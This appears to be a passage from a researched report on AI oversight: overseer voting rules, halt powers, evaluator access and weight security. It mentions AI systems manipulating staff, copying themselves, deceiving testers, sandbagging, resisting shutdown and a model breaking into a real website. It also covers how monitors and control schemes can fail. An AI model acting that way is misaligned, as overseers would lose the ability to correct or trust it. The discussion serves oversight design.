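| Racing in the West | Probably less | Probably less, if the overseer can make all developers wait |
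| Racing with China | Unclear | Unclear, but the overseer would not combine the West's chips |
| Power over AI | Much more concentrated | Concentrated in licensing, while several companies still hold powerful models |
| Exposing wrongdoing | Fewer experts outside the project | Rival experts remain, but may fear losing their licences |
| Number of gambles | Fewer | Fewer only if the overseer refuses some projects |

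The last row matters because a single overseer's approval does not make a project safe. If one overseer examined all five releases in the earlier example and made independent errors at the same 2% rate, the chance of at least one wrong approval would still be 9.6%.

Forethought's comparison mentions a central licensing body that would have to approve the training of significantly more capable AI. The commenter who raised the urn argument thought that such detailed control would amount to centralisation anyway. A defender of the comparison replied that the distinction still matters because no single project would have sole control of an extremely powerful technology. Licensing would keep much of the power to stop any developer from going ahead, while leaving some companies strong enough to expose or resist an abuse. The licensing body could still make mistakes or be captured.

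### Checks inside a single project

If a government does create a single project, it could try to build the checks into it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to do this for a project that the US government controls, without taking a position on whether the government should create one.

Hastings-Woodhouse's central proposal is a board of technical experts under civilian leadership, with legal power from Congress to approve or forbid the training of larger models. Before each major step, such as using a new model inside the project or giving it access to more systems, technical staff would have to present evidence that the step was safe, and the board could allow it only by a supermajority. She bases the proposal partly on the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. Its five members need Senate confirmation,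 and no more than three may belong to the same party.

Junior staff could also stop a training run, much as workers at Toyota can stop a production line by pulling a cord. A technician who saw signs of danger would contact a designated colleague, who would halt the run at once. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Senior staff would have to approve any longer pause, and the board would make the final decision.

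Hastings-Woodhouse would add a team to audit the project's safety practices and another to estimate the risk of catastrophe at each step. Staff could challenge a decision anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to try to resolve the dispute. A separate office would track foreign AI projects, partly because Manhattan Project scientists had overestimated German progress and accepted more risk as a result. The proposal also includes a research programme on verifying international agreements and a plan for AI that does its own research.

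A single project could apply these rules without worrying that a less careful company in the same country would overtake it. Its inspectors would also see things that no developer would willingly show an outsider. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody yet knows how to prove a much more capable model safe, so following her rules would probably require long pauses.

The checks would work better against honest mistakes than against a leader who wanted to remove them. President Trump has dismissed holders of both kinds of office that Hastings-Woodhouse uses as models: about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 and a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that June. A federal judge later found that dismissing the inspectors broke the law but did not reinstate them. A president running the world's most powerful AI project might have even more reason to replace a board that said no.

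The board's remit would also leave a gap. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to rule on technical safety but not on how the government uses AI for strategic purposes, so that the board does not become too powerful. A model could therefore pass every safety test and then help the president seize power. She recommends planning for an internal coup, possibly with an emergency shutdown or military intervention, but treats the wider concentration of power as outside her subject.

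Internal checks are therefore a poor replacement for overseers whose jobs and budgets the project's leader does not control, but the two could work together. The technician's power to stop a training run protects people only while the project employs enough technicians who understand the work and dare to use that power, and AI may eventually do most of that work. Outside inspectors could order an unannounced drill and time the halt, provided that the project's leader could not turn them away.

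## How many overseers should have to agree before a system is released or stopped?

Hastings-Woodhouse would let one technician halt a training run but require a supermajority of her board to approve the next risky step. Rules like these can matter more than the size of the board. Suppose five overseers examine a new AI system, and each has an independent 20% chance (an invented figure) of getting it wrong, either by judging a dangerous system safe or a safe one dangerous. The table shows how often the group would make each mistake.

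| Who has to approve a release | Dangerous system released | Safe system blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 67.2% | 0.03% |
| One overseer, with no others | 20% | 20% |
| At least three of the five | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| At least four of the five | 0.67% | 26.3% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67.2% |

If any one of five overseers can release a system, they will release dangerous systems more than three times as often as a single, equally careful overseer would. If all five must agree, they will almost never release a dangerous system, but they will block two-thirds of the safe ones.

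### When any one overseer can act

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains the problem in the first row. If several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement of whether it would do good, the most optimistic person decides for all of them. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

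In their model, a project has a true value *V*, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each of *N* people estimates *V* with an independent random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, one person holds back from a harmful project with probability *F*(−*V*), so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person would go ahead about 16% of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

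No one in the model is selfish, and no one's estimates are too optimistic on average. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported one or two dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done the same, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

People who know about the curse can correct for it without talking to each other. Each can ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, since that is when their own decision matters. In one version of the model, two people do best if each acts only when they estimate its value at above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

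A simpler remedy is to let one person decide, chosen by an arbitrary rule such as who is tallest. This would cut the release of dangerous systems in the table from 67.2% to 20%, because only one person could make the mistake. A majority vote does better still. In Bostrom and colleagues' calculations, it came close to the result people would get if they knew the project's true value. Those who lose the vote must "comply in action" but can "defy in thought" by continuing to believe the majority is wrong.

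Somebody also has to decide who votes. If only those able to carry out a project can vote, the voters may lean towards approval, because others who judged the project a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. For example, a vote among countries with frontier AI developers would leave out any country that had avoided the technology because it seemed too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem and also ask whether a nation should have a vote if it intends to go ahead whatever the result, but they leave both questions open.

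#### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether history would have gone better if everyone had deferred to the group, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures.

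History is an especially poor guide to extinction, because nobody would survive to study a decision that killed everyone. Ellsberg's leak also differs from releasing a dangerous system because it was a warning. An institution can let any member publish a warning and still require several members to approve a release.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that existing institutions often keep the curse under control. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials will look for those side effects and others can still stop the drug. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. An overseer who approves the release of a model's weights on the internet has no later check to rely on.

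### When any one overseer can block

The curse also works in reverse. If a release needs every overseer's agreement, a single overseer can block it. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed, so 67.2% appears in both columns of the table.

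Armstrong notes that people who can each block a project should raise their estimates of its benefits, since the one who blocks it is probably the most pessimistic. So if four of five overseers approve a system, the fifth should treat their approvals as evidence that it is safe. But she may have seen something the others missed, such as a record of the model copying itself, and she should show it to them before deciding that she is wrong.

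### Majority voting and the Condorcet jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the best-known argument for majority voting in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, so that there can be no tie, vote between two answers, one of them correct. If every voter has the same probability of being right, this probability is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote, and its chance of doing so approaches 100% as it grows. Under these conditions, if each overseer is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time with three overseers, 94.2% with five and 98.8% with eleven.

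The effect reverses if the voters are usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

Real overseers rarely meet the jury theorem's conditions. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) explains that even voters who never influence one another can share evidence and methods, so their errors are not independent.

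Mathematicians can allow for this by considering only cases in which the shared evidence is the same, but in some of those cases the evidence will be misleading and most voters will probably be wrong. Suppose a developer's test results make a dangerous model look safe, and each overseer has only a 40% chance of recognizing the danger. A larger committee is then more likely to approve the model than a smaller one. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it untenable to treat very large groups as infallible.

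### Weighing the two mistakes

Condorcet's theorem treats all wrong answers alike, whereas releasing a dangerous system may be far worse than blocking a safe one. Let *q* be the share of proposed systems that are dangerous, *L* the harm from releasing one of these, and *M* the loss from blocking a safe one. The best rule then depends on the ratio

*R* = *qL* / ((1 − *q*)*M*).

Requiring four approvals instead of three stops another 5.12% of dangerous systems but blocks another 20.48% of safe ones. The second figure is four times the first, so the change is worthwhile only if *R* is above 4. Going from four to five stops another 0.64% of dangerous systems and blocks another 40.96% of safe ones, so this change is worthwhile only if *R* is above 64. If *R* is above 1,024, the overseers should not release anything, because even a system that all five approve is too likely to be dangerous.

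Suppose 1% of proposed systems are dangerous. If releasing a dangerous system is a thousand times as bad as blocking a safe one, *R* is about 10, and requiring four approvals is best. If it is a million times as bad, which is a low estimate for human extinction, *R* is about 10,000. Even requiring unanimous approval is then not strict enough if each overseer is wrong 20% of the time.

The overseers would have to become more accurate. If each were wrong only 5% of the time, unanimity would be the best rule at the same *R*. Under that rule, they would release about three in every ten million dangerous systems and block 23% of the safe ones.

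Shared blind spots weaken the case for strict rules. Suppose one dangerous system in ten has a flaw that fools all five overseers, and each overseer still misjudges 20% of dangerous systems in total. Moving from majority rule to unanimity then lowers the share of dangerous systems released only from 11.0% to 10.0%. If errors about safe systems remain independent, the same change still raises the share of safe systems blocked from 5.8% to 67.2%.

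### What happens when overseers cannot agree

The figures so far assume that everybody votes on the evidence, but overseers may also have different aims. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis studies how such differences affect governments. He defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change a policy. Large changes become harder when there are more veto players, when they are further apart in ideology, and when each is more united internally. By his count, the United States and Italy have many veto players, while Britain and Greece have one. A government with one veto player can change its policies quickly, though it may choose not to.

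Deadlock preserves whatever was already happening. Tsebelis argues that governments with several veto players keep the budget deficits they are used to, which are high in Italy and low in Switzerland, though some economists think such governments run up deficits. He takes no general view on whether this stability is good, since that depends on whether the existing policy is good.

For AI, deadlock among overseers blocks a release if developers need their consent, but it lets a released system keep running if the overseers need one another's consent to stop it. Suppose the five overseers have released a system that later becomes dangerous, and each has an 80% chance of recognising this. If all five must agree to stop it, it keeps running 67.2% of the time. If any one of them can stop it, it keeps running only 0.03% of the time. A treaty that required unanimity for both decisions would therefore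 make systems very hard to release and also very hard to stop after release.

Rule designers can choose what happens when overseers deadlock. For example, approvals could expire after six months unless the overseers renewed them, so deadlock would stop a system instead of leaving it on. But by then hospitals or power companies might depend on the system, and the overseers would feel pressure to renew almost any approval. Critch and Krueger see this as a reason not to build systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

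A developer also gains power by choosing what the overseers vote on. In Tsebelis's theory, someone who can make take-it-or-leave-it proposals will pick the one they like best among those the veto players will accept. If a developer submits a finished model with weak safeguards, overseers who can only accept or refuse may accept it because they prefer it to no model at all. Adding overseers with different aims narrows the range of models the developer can get approved. Letting overseers demand changes would address the problem more directly.

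### Easy to stop, hard to restart

One way to combine these rules is to let any member order a temporary halt but require several to restart the system. Critch and Krueger support letting any one member halt some systems, and suggest that other systems might need full consensus for a shutdown. They compare shared control to a hiring committee, which usually rejects a candidate if one member is strongly opposed, because that member may have noticed a problem that would affect the whole company.

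Letting a single member halt a system has another advantage if the system is hostile. Critch and Krueger imagine a committee member who suspects that the system should be shut down but is afraid to propose it, because the others might vote against her and the system might learn of the proposal and make itself harder to stop. If she can order the halt herself, the system gets less warning.

Suppose any one of the five overseers can halt a running system, and four must agree to restart it. If they learn nothing during the halt and vote as they would have before, 26.3% of safe systems stay off and 0.67% of dangerous ones go back on. Requiring four approvals before release gives the same figures, so the halt only causes a delay. If the overseers instead run new tests and judge the system afresh, with the same 20% error rate, only about 18% of safe systems stay off, because a system now has to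 look dangerous in two separate assessments. About 0.7% of dangerous systems keep running. A halt is therefore most useful if the overseers have tests ready to run.

#### False alarms and abuse

A rule that lets any one person stop a system will produce many false alarms. If the five reviewed a safe system every month, at least one of them would halt it in about eight of the year's twelve reviews. If each halt lasted three days, people would lose the system for about 24 days a year. Critch and Krueger warn that members might halt a shared system so often that it would no longer be worth sharing.

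One solution is to require more people to agree to longer halts. The time limits in this table are invented, and the percentages use the same 20% error rate.

| Members who call for a halt | Longest halt | Chance if the system is dangerous | Chance if the system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 3 days | 99.97% | 67.2% |
| At least two | 30 days | 99.3% | 26.3% |
| At least three | Until a majority lifts it | 94.2% | 5.8% |

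Most false alarms would then stop a system for only three days, and the overseers would still nearly always catch a dangerous system at the first stage. But three days would have to be long enough to investigate. If the necessary tests take two weeks, a dangerous system could restart before the one worried overseer had the results.

A member could also use the threat of a halt to bargain for something else. If she could order a new three-day halt whenever the last one ended, she would have a permanent veto. To prevent this, the rules could require new evidence or a second member's support for another halt on the same grounds. But punishing every mistaken halt would make honest members hesitate to order one.

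Critch and Krueger suggest making the power to halt a system revocable. This needs care, because a captured majority could silence the one member who had noticed a danger. To guard against this, revocation could be delayed until the current halt has ended.

Developers will also want to appeal halts. If a single judge can overrule a halt by deciding that the system is safe, and she is as fallible as the overseers, she will restart 20% of the dangerous systems that reach her. An appeal could instead cover only whether the member followed the rules and acted in good faith. A judge is better able to decide that than whether a model is dangerous. The system should stay off during the appeal, or a developer could escape the halt by appealing.

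Stopping a system can be dangerous. Critch and Krueger observe that a hospital can manage if one doctor stays at home but not if they all do. A pilot can normally take off safely, but not if the air traffic controllers are on strike. If a halt reaches only some of the AI systems that work together, the others may keep running without information they need. The overseers should therefore practise halts before they need one, and decide which systems have to stop together.

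### Plans for overseers with different beliefs

Overseers might avoid some deadlocks by agreeing in advance what to do after each possible test result. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out what a Pareto-optimal plan of this kind looks like when people with different beliefs share one AI system. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for another, judged by each party's own beliefs. They hoped that countries that could agree on such a plan would be more willing to share a powerful system than to race to build one.

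The economist John Harsanyi proved that if the parties have the same beliefs, an efficient plan gives each party's goals a fixed weight and maximises the weighted total. Critch and Russell later proved that when beliefs differ, the weights have to change as events unfold. The system multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

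Suppose A and B start with weights of 0.5 each. A thinks there is a 0.8 chance that a model will try to copy itself during a test, and B thinks the chance is 0.2. If the model does try, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. After rescaling, they are 0.8 and 0.2. If A outpredicted B by the same margin again, A's weight would rise to about 0.94. The system now puts more weight on what A wants because A made the better forecast.

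B might still agree to such a plan, because B expects to win. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30, so splitting it gives each of them 20. If a robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Both prefer the bet beforehand, although one of them will end up with nothing.

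A bet like this is of little use when the dispute is about extinction. Suppose A thinks a system has a 5% chance of killing everyone each year, and B thinks the chance is 1%. If the disaster happens, A's weight rises, but nobody is left to benefit. If everyone survives the year, A's weight falls slightly, because A gave survival a 95% chance and B gave it 99%. After ten years of survival, A's weight would have fallen from 0.5 to about 0.40. If A were right, people would still have about a 60% chance of surviving those ten years, so the more accurate party would probably lose influence.

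The overseers could instead bet on warning signs, such as whether a model deceives its testers. A would then gain weight while there was still time to act. But this works only if A and B make different predictions about the signs. If both expect some deception and disagree only about whether it will lead to disaster, the test result will barely change their weights.

Critch and Russell also assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished trying to persuade each other. Their plan depends on the parties keeping to the contract after one has lost a bet. If B is a government whose weight has fallen to 0.2, it may prefer to leave and build its own system, especially if it already has a copy of the shared one.

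## Can oversight be shared without exposing the models to theft?

Anyone with enough computers can run an AI model once they have its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A government that left a joint project with a copy of the weights could therefore run the model without the other overseers' consent. Each overseer with deep access also adds staff, machines and perhaps a government through which the weights or other secrets could leak.

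Suppose a developer and five overseers each store a copy of the weights, and thieves have an independent 3% chance (an invented figure) of stealing each copy in a given year. The chance that they steal at least one is 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%. If the overseers instead work through the developer's servers, and each connection adds a 0.2% chance of theft, the total chance is about 4%. In this example, the type of access matters more than the number of overseers.

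Attackers have targeted outside evaluators. In 2026, attackers stole a key for using already public models from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An outside test can also go wrong even when no one tries to steal anything. OpenAI describes a cybersecurity test in which a misconfiguration gave its models access to the internet. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one.

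### Weights, methods and findings

A developer can protect a model's valuable weights partly by limiting how much data leaves its servers, because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the servers sent out at most 10 megabytes a day, a thief would need about 270 years to copy it.

That limit would not protect a training method, which may be short enough for an evaluator to write in a paragraph or memorize. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally pass such knowledge between them. Developers can show each evaluator only what her task requires and bind her by contract to keep it confidential. A rival who learns a method must still train a model with it, but could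 use stolen weights immediately.

Dangerous findings, such as a way around a model's safeguards, can be short, and attackers can use them immediately. But the people who have to fix the flaw need to know about them. A way around safeguards usually becomes less dangerous once the developer has fixed the flaw, so overseers can often publish it after a delay. Overseers may have to permanently withhold instructions for making a pathogen, because these remain dangerous.

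### Is a single project easier to guard?

Hadshar and Davidson considered theft in Forethought's comparison of one Western AGI project with several. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on security, and it would probably get the US government's best protection. If four projects each had an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 34%. Merging them would make a theft less likely if the merged project's own risk was below 34%.

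The risk of theft could be higher with a single project, because it would be a more valuable target. Foreign governments might attack it harder and earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project might also have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. The government could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them, without merging them. Hadshar and Davidson think a merged project's weights would be harder to steal but thieves would be more motivated, and they do not know which effect would be larger. They expect merging to work better against weaker thieves than against China, which is highly capable and would have even more reason to try.

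An overseer who examines a model on the developer's servers does not require storing the weights anywhere else, so the risk of keeping them in more places is not a reason to have only one overseer.

Security may still give one government a special position. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. A government that guards a model can also decide which foreigners may see it. The June 2026 order barring foreigners from Fable 5 would also have kept out foreign inspectors. British access to American models was in dispute that year.

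### What overseers need to see

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access also shows the evaluator some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and change the model's internal activity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "outside-the-box" for access to everything around the model, including source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

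| Oversight task | What the overseer needs | Main secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Black-box access, including a version with the safeguards off | Findings |
| Estimate rare behaviour and bring out hidden abilities | Grey-box access | Findings and some design details |
| Look for signs of deception inside the model | White-box access | Design details and possibly weights |
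| Check how the developer trained the model | Training records, source code and earlier versions | Methods |
| Check how the developer handled incidents | Incident logs, monitoring records and staff interviews | Findings and customers' data |

None of these tasks requires the overseer to take a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that even white-box tests can run on the developer's servers or premises. Deeper access still has risks even when the weights stay with the developer. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from its word probabilities, and access to its internal activity could help someone reconstruct parts of the model.

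Overseers who accept only black-box access will miss more. They cannot try every possible question, and black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular signal sets off. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants outsiders to have the same access as employees.

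Some useful oversight needs little contact with the model. For its October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a 2026 review, METR also drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a report and on answers to more than two dozen questions. Charnock and colleagues describe an even more limited exchange, in which OpenAI only attested that its own results did not contradict METR's findings. The attestation revealed almost nothing, but METR had to trust that it was true.

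### Working on the developer's premises

The most developed way to give outsiders deep access is to bring them inside the company, much as nuclear inspectors visit the plants they check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They have no access to customers' data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

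A month later, OpenAI announced pilots with four outside groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what the groups may see, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. Each group gets only what its assessment needs. Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

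Charnock and colleagues list several security measures for such visits, including background checks, escorts, document rooms, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file a visitor opens. Other industries already use these measures, but they take staff time to run, and a log cannot record what a visitor remembers.

The developer also decides what counts as a secret. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. A person familiar with such negotiations told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks. For example, a new training technique might be both a trade secret and the reason a model learned to deceive its testers.

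Evaluators have negotiated some protection against misuse of this exception. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Readers will know that something is missing but not whether it matters, which another overseer with clearance to read the missing passage could tell them.

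### Testing from a distance

Overseers can also connect to the developer's servers from their own offices, while the servers log each request and limit what they send back. Developers already offer black-box tests this way. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes deeper access as "currently highly limited", and outsiders get it only if the developer agrees.

Remote testing still requires the overseer to trust the developer. The developer can read the overseer's questions and train the model to pass them, and the overseer cannot be sure which model is answering.

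Hardware that attests what it is running could help with both. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner should be unable to read. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program inside the enclave and signs the fingerprint with a key the manufacturer built in. An overseer can check the signature from anywhere and send her questions only if the fingerprint matches the program both sides agreed on.

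*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, with Anthropic and the British institute. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied biology questions. The enclave hid the model from the institute and the questions from Anthropic, and the evaluation took less than two hours. The procedure worked, but the partners used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a public set of questions as stand-ins, so the trial did not show that the procedure works for a frontier model. Charnock and colleagues think enclaves and similar tools must become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale. In an earlier post, OpenAI warned that enclaves on ordinary processors had already had security flaws and that versions for AI chips would not be perfect either.

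If several overseers share an enclave, each needs to trust the test program. *From Pilots to Production* (2026), which covers scientific institutions that train models together, recommends that several reviewers inspect and sign a program, and that each institution decide whose signatures it accepts. A single central reviewer would be a bottleneck, and every institution would have to trust it. Overseers from rival states could use the same method without taking each other's word.

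A zero-knowledge proof reveals even less. Suppose the overseers want to know whether a model gets more than 60 of 200 multiple-choice virology questions right. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, runs the test, and proves mathematically whether the model with that fingerprint scored above 60. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. This is still a research project for frontier models, because generating proofs for such large computations takes too much computing power.

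Proofs and enclaves can also verify only the results of tests that somebody has agreed to run. If a model deliberately gives wrong answers to hide its knowledge, the developer can produce a valid proof of a misleading score. An investigator who can follow up on anything strange is more likely to notice this, but she also learns more secrets.

### Splitting the key to a model

Overseers may want to control when a model runs, as well as examine it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among several people so that only a large enough group can recover it.

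Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three overseers should be able to recover it. Draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, with a randomly chosen slope of 3, so that *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Give the overseers one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Two points fix a line, so any two overseers can draw it and read off the 7. But the overseer with only (1, 10) can draw a line from her point to any number on the axis, so she learns nothing about the secret. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes every possible secret equally likely.)

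The key that decrypts a model's weights could be split among three overseers so that any two shares recover it. If a thief has an independent 5% chance of stealing each share, the chance of getting at least two is about 0.7%. If each overseer held the whole key, the chance of getting it from at least one of them would be about 14%. Adding key-holders therefore need not make theft easier if enough shares are required.

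Critch and Krueger call the wider idea shareable execution control, which gives each stakeholder control over some aspect of how a system runs. Their simplest example is a computer that needs passwords from several users before it will run a program. The number of shares required also determines who can stop it. Suppose there are three overseers, each with one share, and the machine needs fresh shares every morning. If all three shares are required, any overseer can halt the model by refusing, and all three must agree to restart it. If two shares are enough, two overseers must refuse before it halts.

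The models are most exposed to theft when the overseers combine their shares, because whoever runs the computer that combines them could copy the key or the decrypted weights. The overseers could combine the shares inside an enclave, or use secure multi-party computation, which works on the shares without reconstructing the secrets. For example, they could add a second secret, 5, to the earlier secret, 7. The second secret is on the line *y* = 5 + 2*x*, where the overseers' points are at heights 7, 9 and 11. If each overseer adds her heights on the two lines, they get 17, 22 and 27. These lie on a line that crosses the vertical axis at 12, which gives them the sum without anyone seeing either secret.

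*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests that a developer could split every parameter of a model into shares like these. But multiplying numbers that are split into shares usually requires the parties to exchange messages, and a large model may need hundreds of billions of multiplications for each word. Running a frontier model entirely on shares is not yet practical, although splitting a key is a mature technique.

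Critch and Krueger also worry about relying on cryptography alone, and suggest giving different parties physically separate parts of a model. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested how well this would protect the model, by removing some of a trained model's parameters and measuring how much training it would take to restore its performance. Models that had learned to play games by trial and error were harder to restore than models that had learned to recognise images. The type and position of the missing parameters mattered more than their number. Martic and colleagues concluded that splitting might work where training is very expensive. Unlike one of Shamir's shares, however, a stolen part of a model helps the thief reconstruct the rest.

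None of these methods controls a copy the developer may have kept from before the split, or a similar model that another company may train. Sharing control also fails if enough overseers collude, a limit that *Comparison of encrypted control approaches and tutorial on dynamic systems* (2022) states for its own use of secret sharing. If a falsified safety report deceives honest overseers, they will supply their shares and unlock a dangerous system.

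### Which tasks can many overseers share?

The need for secrecy does little to limit how many overseers can vote on a release, hold shares of a key, choose test questions or read a report with the dangerous details removed. Many can also run ordinary black-box tests. Fewer should have access to a version of the model with its safeguards off, because one dishonest tester could use it to plan an attack.

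The limit is tightest for training methods, source code and unfixed flaws, because a person can memorize them. Even for these, the number of overseers may matter less than who they are. Suppose 500 employees already know a training method, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 39%, and adding 12 equally trustworthy evaluators raises it to about 40%. If the 12 instead work for rival governments and each has a 5% chance of leaking the method, the total rises to about 67%.

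A developer might therefore admit a few small teams to its most sensitive work and let a larger group of governments vote on the teams' findings. At least two teams with different employers and methods should examine the same parts of the system, so that the governments don't all share one team's blind spots. The governments could choose the teams together so that the developer doesn't pick its own inspectors.

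## Whose oversight would governments and the public accept?

A government that loses a vote about a dangerous model may ignore the result, especially if it never thought the voters had the right to decide. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing violations. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. The public may trust a captured agency because it has good publicity, or reject an honest one because nobody consulted them.

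If a member state accepts an oversight board's right to decide, it has a reason to keep a model off when the board orders a halt, even if it thinks the halt is unnecessary. A state that joined only out of self-interest may switch the model back on as soon as its interests change.

Buchanan and Keohane also argue that the standard for legitimacy must be lower than the standard for justice. Governments disagree about what makes an institution just. If each supported only an institution that met its own ideal, no institution would have enough support to work.

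### What gives an overseer the right to rule?

Political scientists usually give three grounds for an institution's legitimacy: the people subject to it can take part fairly, it produces good results, or it follows an open procedure. Good results are hard to use as evidence when the danger is extinction. If a fatal release had a 1% chance of happening each year without any oversight, a useless overseer would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and could then take credit for a record it did nothing to produce.

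Buchanan and Keohane argue that state consent is not enough to make an international body legitimate. Many states are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' rights, so a government's consent may be poor evidence of what its people would accept. Consent can also be nominal. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* gives the example of poor countries that accepted new trade rules in the Uruguay Round of 1986–94 because their alternatives were unattractive.

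Buchanan and Keohane think it equally unrealistic to hold global bodies to the democratic standards that people apply to states. Their own standard has three parts:

- Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution.
- It must respect basic human rights, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide better, and live up to its own goals and procedures.
- It must give outsiders enough information to check its performance and to challenge its goals.

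They think an institution has a stronger claim to rule the more items it satisfies, but they don't treat every item as a strict requirement. They also don't think everyone affected must take part, at least for now.

Informing outsiders is the hardest requirement for an AI overseer to meet. The MAGIC consortium would keep its most advanced research secret, even from most of its own members. The US government suspended Fable 5 without giving details, so foreign customers could not judge whether the government had a good reason.

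### Should everyone at risk have a say?

Many people think anyone who might die from a decision should have some say in it. Extinction would kill everyone, so this principle seems to give everyone a say in whether to risk it.

In votes on global rules, some people usually have much more at stake than others. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, notes that on the philosopher Thomas Christiano's theory, a law would be illegitimate if people with unequal stakes had equal votes on it. This is largely not a problem with extinction, because everyone would lose their life. The possible gains from AI are still unequal, since a patient with an incurable disease may benefit far more from a new model than a worker it replaces.

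The usual reply is that competence and speed matter more than public acceptance. Passengers don't vote on how to land an aeroplane, and the world's eight billion people cannot all assess a safety report. A committee may also be too slow to stop a rogue AI that is already spreading.

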